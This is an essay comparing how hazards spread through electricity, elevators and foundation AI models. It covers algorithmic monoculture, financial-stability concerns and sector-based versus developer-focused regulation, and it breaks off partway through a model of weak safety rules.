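# Electricity, the elevator and AI models: how hazards spread through a technology that many industries share

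## How electricity, the elevator and AI models came to serve many industries at once

Enabling infrastructure is technology that many industries rely on but do not make or control. Electric power is the clearest example, and the elevator is a less obvious one. Hotels, hospitals, department stores, offices and workshops all came to depend on elevators, though hardly any of them could have built one. In the 2020s, large AI models began to play a similar role, as software companies built products for medicine, banking, law and retail on models that a few developers had trained.

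A technology that serves many industries can expose all of them to its hazards. Electricity and the elevator have done so for well over a century, long enough to leave a record of accidents, breakdowns and remedies. AI models have no comparable record yet, which is the main reason to study the older cases.

### From the steam engine to the power company

Until late in the nineteenth century, most American factories ran on a single source of power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and how leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room and sometimes in the whole factory.

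Electric motors entered this system in stages. From 1883 some owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One such motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. In the 1890s engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. In the last stage, which became common only after the First World War, owners gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

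Saving energy was a minor reason for the change, since power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. Manufacturers gained far more from being able to rearrange the factory. They could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had hung, and add a new wing without rebuilding the drive system. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, said in 1901 that factories often got 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

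A longer study by Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), gives the share of each source in the total horsepower available for driving factory machinery:

| Year | Steam engines | Water power | Electric motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 81% | 13% | 5% |
| 1909 | 65% | 7% | 25% |
| 1919 | 39% | 3% | 53% |
| 1929 | 16% | 1% | 78% |

The last row slightly overstates the shift to electricity, because some of the growth in electric horsepower was spare capacity. A factory with a motor on every machine needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as one that drove the same machines in groups, since each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. But the horsepower of steam engines driving machinery directly fell by about 40 percent between 1919 and 1929, so electric motors were also replacing steam engines.

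The source of the electricity also changed, which matters more for the spread of hazards. In 1909 factories generated the current for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, but ten years later they bought the current for 57 percent of it from electric utilities. Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* traces how the utilities grew. The first systems, such as the station that Thomas Edison opened in lower Manhattan in 1882, were local and expensive. Alternating current then allowed large plants to send power over long distances. These systems were expensive to build, but adding a customer cost little. A single network therefore looked cheaper than several overlapping ones, and governments granted utilities exclusive territories. Many of the new customers were small firms that had previously rented floor space that came with power from somebody else's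 drive shaft.

Factory owners had traded one risk for another, though few probably thought of it that way. A breakdown inside the factory now stopped one machine instead of all of them, but a failure at the power station would stop the factory, its competitors and unrelated businesses nearby.

### How the elevator came to depend on electricity

Hoists are ancient, and industry was using them by the early nineteenth century. *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray, describes a five-story mill at Belper, England, that had a belt-driven platform for goods and workers soon after 1800. The great weakness of hoists was that the platform fell when the rope broke.

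Elisha Otis, a factory engineer from Yonkers, found a remedy and demonstrated it at the Crystal Palace exhibition in New York. American Heritage's *All Safe, Gentlemen, All Safe!* (2025) dates the demonstration to 1853, while Gray dates it to 1854. Otis fastened the hoisting rope to a large steel wagon spring above the platform, and the pull of the rope kept the spring bent. When an assistant cut the rope, the spring straightened and pushed iron teeth into notches in the guide rails on either side, and the platform stopped after dropping an inch or two.

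Otis seems to have intended his brake for freight. Other people saw that it made carrying passengers reasonable, and passenger elevators changed the value of a building's upper floors. Before the elevator, rent fell with every flight of stairs. According to Stephen Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators*, the first commercial passenger elevator with the brake went into the Haughwout department store in Manhattan in 1857. CNN reports that the store shut it down after three years because customers would not accept it. Hotels were more willing to adopt the elevator, and in its 1869 catalogue the Otis company assured hotel owners that their top floors would become "the best and most profitable parts of the house."

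Office buildings adopted the elevator next. The insurance executive Henry Hyde had become convinced by the Haughwout elevator that offices could profit from the machine, and Liplain (2017) notes in *First Elevators* that his Equitable Life Building opened with elevators in 1870. Builders had regarded about five stories as the limit for offices, but within a few years New York had a ten-story telegraph building. Ten stories was roughly the limit for brick and stone, because the lower walls of a taller building had to be so thick that they left too little space on the ground floor. Builders could go higher only with the iron or steel frame, available from 1885, so the skyscraper depended on the frame as well as the elevator.

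Early passenger elevators ran on steam, and faster ones from the 1870s ran on water pressure. Electric motors arrived in the 1890s. According to TIME, the inventor Frank Sprague installed the first bank of electric elevators at 253 Broadway in New York. His motors of 1885 had been the first reliable ones of more than one horsepower. In 1903 the Otis company introduced a machine in which a motor at the top of the shaft turns a grooved wheel, with the car hanging from one end of the cables and a counterweight from the other. Builders who used it didn't have to sink long cylinders into the rock, as one common type of water-powered elevator required. Most new buildings of more than five or six stories came to use electric machines of this general kind.

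The public was slower to trust the electric elevator, which alarmed both people who feared electricity and people who feared heights. Several decades passed between Siemens's first demonstration model and electric elevators that served more than 20 stories, according to IEEE REACH's *The Electric Elevator* (2019). Water-powered elevators stayed in use in older buildings. American Heritage lists survivors in a New York hotel and a department store, a Chicago hospital and the Boston Athenaeum, a library, which suggests how many kinds of institution had come to rely on elevators. As electric elevators took over, the upper floors of such buildings came to depend on the power supply as well as the elevator.

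### Foundation models and the products built on them

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and that others adapt to many products. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021. In training, a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text, images or other data well across a huge and varied collection of examples. Companies in different industries can then adapt the finished model by writing instructions for it, connecting it to their documents, or training it a little further on specialized material. Anything one party builds this way on another party's model is called a downstream product.

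A hospital can use such a model without dealing with its developer. In April 2023, Microsoft and Epic, a company whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, announced that they would add models developed by OpenAI to Epic's software. UC San Diego Health was among the first to try the models, using them to help answer messages from patients. When a patient writes, Epic's software combines the message with instructions and relevant parts of the patient's record, then sends everything to a model on Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out computing power over the internet. The model returns a draft reply, which a doctor or nurse edits, discards or sends.

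Four organizations thus influence each message. OpenAI decides how to train the model and when to replace it. Microsoft runs the computers and controls access to them. Epic writes the instructions and chooses which parts of the record the model receives, and the hospital decides which staff may use the drafts and how carefully they must check them. In the same spring, Morgan Stanley, a bank, was using OpenAI's technology to help its financial advisers search the firm's research library. A change at OpenAI could have affected both the bank and the hospital, though they had no dealings with each other.

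The economics of AI models are partly those of the early power companies. Training a model costs a great deal up front and serving each further customer costs comparatively little, so a developer gains by selling the same model to as many industries as possible. Buyers have more choice than a factory owner had in 1920. Several developers compete, and some publish their models' weights, so a bank with enough computers can download a model and run it on its own premises, much as the factories of 1909 made their own current. Unlike those factories, which avoided the power station's troubles, the bank still gets whatever faults the developer trained into the model.

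### How widely businesses use AI

The best regular measure of AI use by businesses in the United States is a Census Bureau survey conducted every two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0 percent of businesses were using AI by December 2026, up 0.4 percentage points from the previous survey. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was above 60 percent.

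Use varies a good deal by industry, and the published breakdowns come from different months, so they serve better for ranking industries than for adding them up. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives figures for early May, when the national rate was 19.8 percent:

| Industry | Businesses using AI, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% |
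| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Retail trade | about 14% |

AI use in health care is slightly above average. In late September and early October, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, against 24.6 percent of all businesses, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied. Industries that consist largely of physical work use it less. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* finds agriculture, transportation and construction well behind in the national data, with manufacturing in the lower half. These industries may not stay behind. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), which draws on a survey of individual workers, finds that their use of generative AI is highest in finance and professional services but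 has grown fastest in manufacturing.

Counting businesses also understates how many people work where AI is in use, because large firms adopt it more often. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure for businesses, with more than half paying for an AI product in September 2026. Its data appear to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider, and those customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

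The quarter of businesses that use AI today is not comparable to the quarter of factory horsepower that was electric in 1909. Devine's figures measure how much of the driving power was electric, while the Census Bureau counts any business that has used AI for any function in the past two weeks. A firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot therefore counts as much as a firm that could not operate without AI. None of these surveys' headline figures show how many businesses depend on the same model, which would be the most useful number for understanding how hazards spread.

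### How one hazard reaches many users

A danger can spread from a shared technology to many industries by three routes, and different people need to act on each.

In a supply failure, the shared technology stops working or its supplier withdraws it, and everyone who relies on it loses it. Small firms that rented shaft power in large buildings faced this risk on a modest scale, because if the landlord's engine broke down, every tenant's machines would stop, whatever the tenant made. Similarly, an interruption at a cloud AI service could leave a hospital without its draft replies and a bank without its research tool on the same morning. Users can protect themselves with a spare supply if they can afford one.

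A shared defect is a flaw in the common technology itself, so every user receives it. Otis's brake, for example, worked well on slow elevators, but it stopped a car so abruptly that it would injure the people inside if the car was already falling at several hundred feet a minute. Any building that paired that brake with a fast car had the same problem, and better maintenance would not have fixed it. In 1878 Otis's son Charles invented a brake that slowed a runaway car gradually. Similarly, a foundation model might misread a particular abbreviation in medical notes, and the error would turn up in the products of every vendor that used the model to read such notes. Switching to a spare copy of the same model would not help, and the developer usually has to make the repair.

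A point-of-use hazard comes from how one user installs, maintains or operates the technology. In February 1861, Gray writes, workers at a New York factory had just replaced the hoisting rope on an Otis elevator, and somebody had failed to secure it properly. The rope came loose as the loaded car started down from the fifth floor. The brake did not take hold until the second floor, and the shock killed an employee. Otis replied that the safety of elevators depends "in some measure upon their reasonable care and usage by the operator." That was fair about the rope, but Otis also found that the car's frame had been bent so badly that the spring could not act, and a better design might have tolerated that. A badly fastened rope endangers one building. Such a hazard reaches many industries only because thousands of owners can make the same mistake, as thousands of offices might let staff send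 out AI drafts without reading them.

Any of these can also start a cascade, in which one system's failure causes others that depend on it to fail. When the power goes out in a tall building, the elevators stop, and a hospital on the upper floors may be unable to move patients to surgery even if its emergency generator keeps the operating room lit. AI adds a step or two to the chain, because a model in a data center also needs power, and software that uses the model needs both.

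People who know this history can draw different conclusions about AI. Some think the shared technology is the main danger, because a flaw or outage in a single foundation model can reach every product that relies on it. Others think the people who use a technology can control its hazards best, since a hospital and a bank run different risks with the same model and know their own business better than its developer does. Still others think AI differs too much from motors and hoists for either precedent to be a useful guide.

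## The view that the shared technology is itself the main danger

People who regard the shared technology as the main danger argue that when many organizations rely on one component, the whole group faces a danger that no single member can notice or remove. A hospital can check the messages its software drafts, and a bank can check its own research summaries, but neither can see whether the same mistake is turning up in both. Proponents of this view usually compare the situation to farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. They call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or component.

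### Flaws that every product inherits

Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, made this argument early, when few companies had built anything on such models. Because developers can adapt one model to many tasks, AI products grow more alike, and every adapted product inherits the original's defects. Improvements spread the same way, so they saw an advantage as well as a danger. But flaws are hard to find beforehand. Researchers had trouble explaining why a model gave a particular answer, and developers train a foundation model without a particular task in mind, so they have no short list of uses to test.

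A vendor that finds such a flaw can correct its own product, but the flaw remains in other vendors' products until somebody tells them or the developer. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues thought that developers of foundation models should take more care than developers of ordinary ones. They also wrote that "homogenization is not inevitable," and they called for more research on whether similar training data really makes products fail alike. Their argument explained how flaws could spread but didn't establish how often they do. Later researchers have tried to measure this by comparing the errors of different AI systems.

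### How a more accurate algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Bommasani and colleagues worried about defects. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that harm can also arise when many people rely on the same algorithm, even if it works as intended.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms and that neither can observe. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a ranking from an outside vendor. The two firms' staff are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but every firm that uses it receives the same list. The firms hire in a random order. Each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list, and candidates accept whatever offer they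 get.

A small example with numbers chosen for illustration shows what can go wrong under the Mallows model, one of the paper's formulas for error-prone rankings. Of three candidates, one is a star worth 1 to either firm and the other two are worth almost nothing, so a firm's expected gain is just its chance of hiring the star. Each firm's staff have an accuracy of 2, which means each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. The six possible rankings then have weights of 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 21. The star comes first in two of them, with weights of 8 and 4, so the staff put the star first 12 times in 21, or 57 percent of the time. The algorithm has an accuracy of 2.2 and puts the star first 60 percent of the time.

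If both firms rely on their staff, the firm that chooses first misses the star 42.9 percent of the time. When it does, the second firm also misses the star 27.0 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives an 11.6 percent chance that neither firm hires the star. One of them hires the star in the remaining 88.4 percent of cases, and since each is equally likely to choose first, each has a 44.2 percent chance of hiring the star.

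If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the first two people on its list, so they miss the star whenever it ranks the star last, which happens 12.4 percent of the time. Each firm's chance of hiring the star falls to 43.8 percent. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than either firm's staff, but nobody assesses the candidates independently of it.

The firms might be expected to notice this and go back to their own judgment. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the star under each combination of choices:

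| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. The first firm to adopt it gains 2.1 percentage points, partly by taking the star more often before its rival can. The rival recovers 0.7 points by adopting the algorithm too, which lowers the first firm's result by 2.5 points. Both firms end up worse off than when they started, and neither can do better by dropping the algorithm alone.

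Kleinberg and Raghavan proved more generally that, however accurate the firms' staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would do better on average if neither used it. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on a list must still be better on average than the second name on that list. Second, a firm choosing second must be better off if its rival chose with a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow down every driver.

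### Where the result stops holding

The trap depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than the staff. In the case above, it exists when the algorithm's accuracy is between about 2.13 and 2.31. Below that range, a firm whose rival has adopted the algorithm does better by keeping its own staff, and above it, the algorithm is accurate enough that both firms gain by sharing it.

Whether sharing does harm also depends on how rankings go wrong. In the Plackett–Luce model, where a ranker fills each place on the list with a fresh random choice among the candidates left, the second name on a shared list is as good as the first remaining name on a new one. Sharing then does no harm, and firms should use the best ranking available. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that for one other common kind of error, with 15 candidates, a firm could even do better by using the same list as its rival than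 by using an equally accurate list of its own.

Real firms may also depart from the ranking, whereas firms in the model always hire the top remaining candidate. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that results can improve drastically when firms consider how their rivals will use the same ranking.

The losses in the paper's own examples are small. In one with three candidates, the firms do about 4 percent worse, and in one with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Robert Kleinberg (not Jon, who wrote the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos proved a general limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). With any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, the best possible outcome is worth at most twice what firms reach when each pursues its own interest.

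That is reassuring, but a loss of up to half is still large, and the proof depends on certain conditions. No candidate can have negative value. More importantly, every source of advice must be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An algorithm that consistently underrates good candidates from a particular school breaks that condition, and the upper bound on the loss then rises with the size of the bias, without limit in the worst case. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of defect that Bommasani and colleagues had in mind.

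I think the model's logic matters more than its percentages. It shows that even careful testing of an algorithm at one firm isn't enough to decide whether an industry should adopt it.

 The harm would also be hard to notice, since it can continue at a low level without any breakdown to draw attention to it.

### What financial authorities fear

Financial regulators worry about banks relying on the same technology because a banking system can usually absorb one bank's mistake but may not absorb the same mistake at many banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains that if many lenders used the same AI model components or data, an undetected error could lead them all to underestimate the same risks and lend too cheaply to the same borrowers. When the loans went bad, the banks would take losses at the same time and cut lending to everyone else. The Bank compares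 this to the 2008 financial crisis, which grew partly out of a collective mispricing of risk.

Trading could go wrong in a similar way. Firms whose models lead them to hold the same assets may all have to sell at once when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. The Bank also considers an outage at a major AI supplier, which could leave many firms unable to make urgent payments.

The Bank acknowledged that some of these scenarios were far off. In April 2025 the use of AI to manage credit risk was still at an early stage, and the trading firms the Bank had spoken to tended to build their own models. But it also had evidence that users can't see how the AI they buy works. In a 2024 survey, about half of the responding financial firms said they had only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

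The Bank has since begun using scenario exercises and simulations to test for herding, the tendency of firms to act alike, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Early research suggests that herding may depend on the kind of AI. In simulations for *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run. Large language models were less prone to runs, but their behavior varied and was hard to predict. Sharing a type of technology therefore doesn't guarantee that firms will act alike.

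The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities but can't bind them, has concentrated on suppliers. In October 2025 the FSB (2025) pointed out that financial institutions rely on a few critical providers that are hard to replace. It acknowledged that authorities struggle to monitor this dependence, or correlations between markets, because they have little data and the suppliers disclose too little. In August 2026 the FSB (2026) published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, urging authorities to support the safe release of frontier models, mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks.

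The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is concerned instead about finance. Its *Progress and peril* (June 2026) warns mainly about whether the huge investment in AI can last and how vulnerable the financial system has become. A companion statement, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline*, adds that borrowing increasingly pays for AI. If a supplier collapsed under its debts, all its customers could lose access to its models. That danger comes from common ownership and finance, and it would exist even if the models had no flaws.

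### Duties, disclosure and variety

If the danger lies in the shared component, the first remedy is to put duties on whoever makes it. Britain already has a legal framework for this in finance, a 2023 law that created special oversight for outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England expects that some suppliers of AI models could come under it.

Authorities also need to know which institutions depend on which models. A bank may know which software it buys without knowing which model the software uses, and no bank can see its competitors' arrangements. Discovering that forty lenders rely on one model therefore requires collecting information from all of them. The FSB has taken cautious steps in this direction. Its draft guidance of June 2026 listed 12 practices for financial institutions. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), these include attention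 to supply-chain concentration and business continuity planning. The final version appeared in October, according to *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026). Such guidance covers how each institution manages its own risks, but it does not map dependencies across the industry.

The most distinctive proposal is deliberate variety. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that two of those critics, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, would make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending. Creel has proposed a milder remedy, in which each firm adds some randomness to its screening so that an applicant whom the algorithm underrates still has a chance of reaching a human reader. The hiring model explains why firms might need outside pressure to vary their methods. A firm that keeps a less accurate method bears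 the disadvantage itself, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

Variety helps only if the alternatives fail differently. A second supplier protects a bank when the first one shuts down, but it offers much less protection against a flaw that both suppliers' models learned from the same data. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) describes most developers as using the same basic design and training method. A regulator who counts five suppliers could therefore greatly overestimate how many independent judgments they provide.

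### Whether a better shared component is still worth having

One objection to this view is that a shared component may still reduce total harm if it is much better than what it replaces. Suppose 100 hospitals each use their own software to check prescriptions, and each misses 10 dangerous ones a year. If a shared model cut each hospital's misses to 6, the total would fall from 1,000 to 600. The remaining misses might be the same kind of error at every hospital, but that would not make any of them worse for the patient.

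For cases like this the objection seems right. It is weaker where organizations serve as one another's backup, because the average number of errors is then a poor guide to the harm. A borrower whom one bank wrongly refuses can try another, and a bank in trouble can sell assets to a healthier one, but neither option works if every bank has made the same mistake. Insurers similarly fear claims that all arrive at once.

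Hedden and Raghavan take the objection further, which is notable because Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper. They reject the common complaint that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms the firms use, although different people may lose out. This argument concerns who gets a job, not whether a human looks at each application. Bommasani (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that applicants would have to apply widely to be sure of a human review. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when it comes from one algorithm than from dozens.

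They also suggest averaging many independent assessments into one ranking, to keep the benefits of variety within a shared system. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined ranking produced better selections than separate rankings did, and an ordinary shared ranking did worst. But somebody would have to keep collecting the independent assessments, and people buy an algorithm largely to avoid that work.

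Hedden and Raghavan find the complaint about learning the most convincing. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may rate the candidate as weak and stop showing the profile, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the rating. When there are separate systems, each has its own chance of giving that person a trial. In simulations where users always took the option that looked best so far, separate groups identified the better of two options more often than one group that pooled its experience. Large platforms such as Netflix and LinkedIn reduce the problem by deliberately showing some results they are less sure about.

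## The view that hazards are best controlled where the technology is used

The same electric current can light an office, drive a saw or ignite the gas in a coal mine. Many precautions depend on how each customer uses the current, which a power company can't know in advance. In the United States, the National Electrical Code, which most states adopt in some form, has separate requirements for hospitals, swimming pools and places where dust or vapor could explode. Federal mining rules require special equipment where gas can collect.

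People who want to govern AI by its uses think society made electricity safe largely by letting those who understood the dangers of a mine or a hospital write the rules for using electricity there. They would make health regulators responsible for AI in medicine and financial regulators for AI in banking. The history of electricity supports them only in part, because the electrical code also has general rules for wires and circuit breakers in almost every kind of building.

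### Regulating effects instead of technology

Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* makes the simplest version of the historical argument. When railroads spread, governments regulated their rates and the safety of their workers, but not the tracks and switches. With the telegraph and telephone, they asked whether companies gave customers access on fair terms. The essay compares regulating AI itself to regulating the wind, and recommends stormproofing the houses instead.

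The railroad example supports this view less than it seems to. Many workers lost fingers or died joining railroad cars by hand, and in 1893 Congress responded by requiring automatic couplers and power brakes. The law was meant to reduce injuries, but it did so by specifying equipment. Elevator rules similarly required interlocks, which keep a car from moving until the landing door is locked. It is sensible to start from the harm, but the remedy may still be a change to the technology.

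Brookings also acknowledges two difficulties. In the past, one specialized agency could often oversee a technology's effects, but AI is spreading so widely that almost every part of government would need to understand it. Governments also used to have more time. The spindle, an early machine of the Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe.

### Why adoption might be slow enough to regulate

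The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has as a central question whether AI leaves regulators enough time. They call AI "normal" because they think it is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society but remained tools people could control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to adopt those products. They expect the economic effects to take decades, though the methods may improve very quickly.

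Their main precedent is the electric factory. Drawing on the economic historian Paul David, they note that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Owners first had to rearrange their factories and change how they hired, trained and organized workers. The economist Tyler Cowen uses the same precedent in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* to argue that human bottlenecks will keep AI from remaking the economy in a year or two.

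Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. They collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior or outcomes, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex software can fail in ways that are hard to catch beforehand. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

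If AI spreads slowly, regulators can learn from early failures like this one before most hospitals have bought the product.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of this forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. By August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it, and it accounted for 5.3 percent of working hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls its use at work "widespread but shallow," because in most of the occupations and tasks where it appears, fewer than half of workers use it.

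But AI has spread quickly by some measures. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to reach a similar level of adoption at work. About 40.5 percent of workers use it for their jobs. Assuming these workers work the same hours as everybody else, they spend an average of about 13 percent of their working time using it, or five hours in a 40-hour week.

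Hours are also a poor measure of danger. A doctor who asks a chatbot one dosing question a week adds almost nothing to the total hours, but one wrong answer could kill a patient. And slow adoption mostly protects organizations that have not yet adopted AI, because once a hospital has connected its records to a model, a new version can arrive overnight.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accept that companies can now release new capabilities to users instantly, but argue that people's habits still change slowly. In 2024, about 12 percent of American doctors surveyed reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Doctors are also bound by malpractice law and professional codes, whichever tools they use.

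These restraints work on people who want to do their jobs well. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organization to change its ways. They still oppose restricting the release of models, because they expect openly available ones to catch up within months. They would rather strengthen the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan adds that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern of gradual change, such as AI that improves itself by automating AI research.

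### What a hospital regulator knows that a developer doesn't

The practical argument for sector regulators is that they know which errors are dangerous in their field, and it holds however quickly the technology is adopted. Doctors used to write "U" for units of insulin, and a hurried U can look like a zero, which turns 10 units into 100. A hospital regulator knows that this mistake can kill, while a developer may know only that its model sometimes misreads abbreviations. In a shop's stock list, the same fault would cause nothing worse than a wrong order.

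The hospital also has remedies the developer lacks. It can set a maximum dose in its ordering software, have a pharmacist check unusual orders, and fall back on a fixed rule when the model gives no usable answer. The developer can't see the patient or the hospital's procedures, and it can't foresee every use of a general model, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be impossible for developers to manage the risks of every use.

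Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about deliberate misuse. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, because it doesn't include the rest of the plan. If the developer blocks all such requests, honest businesses lose a useful tool, but if it allows them, thieves can use it too. They would therefore put the main defenses in email filters, web browsers and staff training.

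They still give developers, along with the organizations that use AI, the main responsibility for accidents, and they support some duties for developers, such as disclosing information about their models. They also share the worry about many products relying on one model, which they compare to the way computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. But they fear that licensing developers would leave even fewer models to choose from, so they prefer many suppliers and many regulators.

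The two camps have also moved closer together. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls for a broad set of defenses, with more attention to society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Bommasani was the lead author of the 2021 paper that warned that products inherit a foundation model's flaws.

### How sector rules have worked so far

A regulator can oversee a technology according to its use, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medical devices. American law defines a medical device by its intended use. The FDA therefore has authority over a program that looks for tumors in scans but not over one that summarizes office meetings, even if both rely on the same model.

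Narayanan and Kapoor describe self-driving cars in more detail. Federal, state and local agencies share the work of setting standards, collecting evidence and overseeing companies, and a company that performs badly can lose its license. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety results of the four companies they compare. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped determine which companies succeeded, though four companies is a small sample.

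They contrast cars with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually work out whether the car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI resemble social media more than cars. An applicant may never learn that a hiring algorithm wrongly rejected them, so an employment regulator could wait a long time for a complaint.

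Sector regulation also needs capable regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their 2026 essay that the American government is poor at the ordinary work their approach requires, such as passing laws, funding programs and coordinating agencies. A plan that relies on dozens of agencies is more exposed to this problem than one that relies on one.

### How a rule for specialists can make products less safe

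Even capable sector regulators could do harm if their rules are too weak. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how with a formal model of two companies. A developer makes a general AI model, and a specialist adapts it for one industry. They act in a fixed order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
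2. The companies agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the general model.
4. The specialist either leaves the safety level as it is or raises it.
5. The companies share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, where safety is the only thing that matters, each company's profit is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work:

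Developer's profit = δ*rs* − *c*₀*d*²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)*rs* − *c*₁(*s* − *d*)²

Here *d* is the safety of the developer's model, *s* is the safety of the finished product, and δ is the developer's share of the revenue. Each unit of safety brings in revenue *r*, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two companies' costs. Each company's cost rises with the square of its safety work, so doubling the work quadruples the cost.

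The table shows the case where *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's model | Finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist: 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist: 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
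| Developer: 0.50; specialist: 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the safety of any model the developer supplies. If the developer supplies a less safe model, the finished product is less safe by the same amount, and the developer loses revenue.

Requiring the specialist to meet a minimum safety level of 0.40 lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer can stop doing safety work, because the specialist must still bring the product up to the minimum. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves costs of 0.06, so its profit rises by 0.01. The specialist does all the safety work and stays in business only because it still makes a profit of 0.04.

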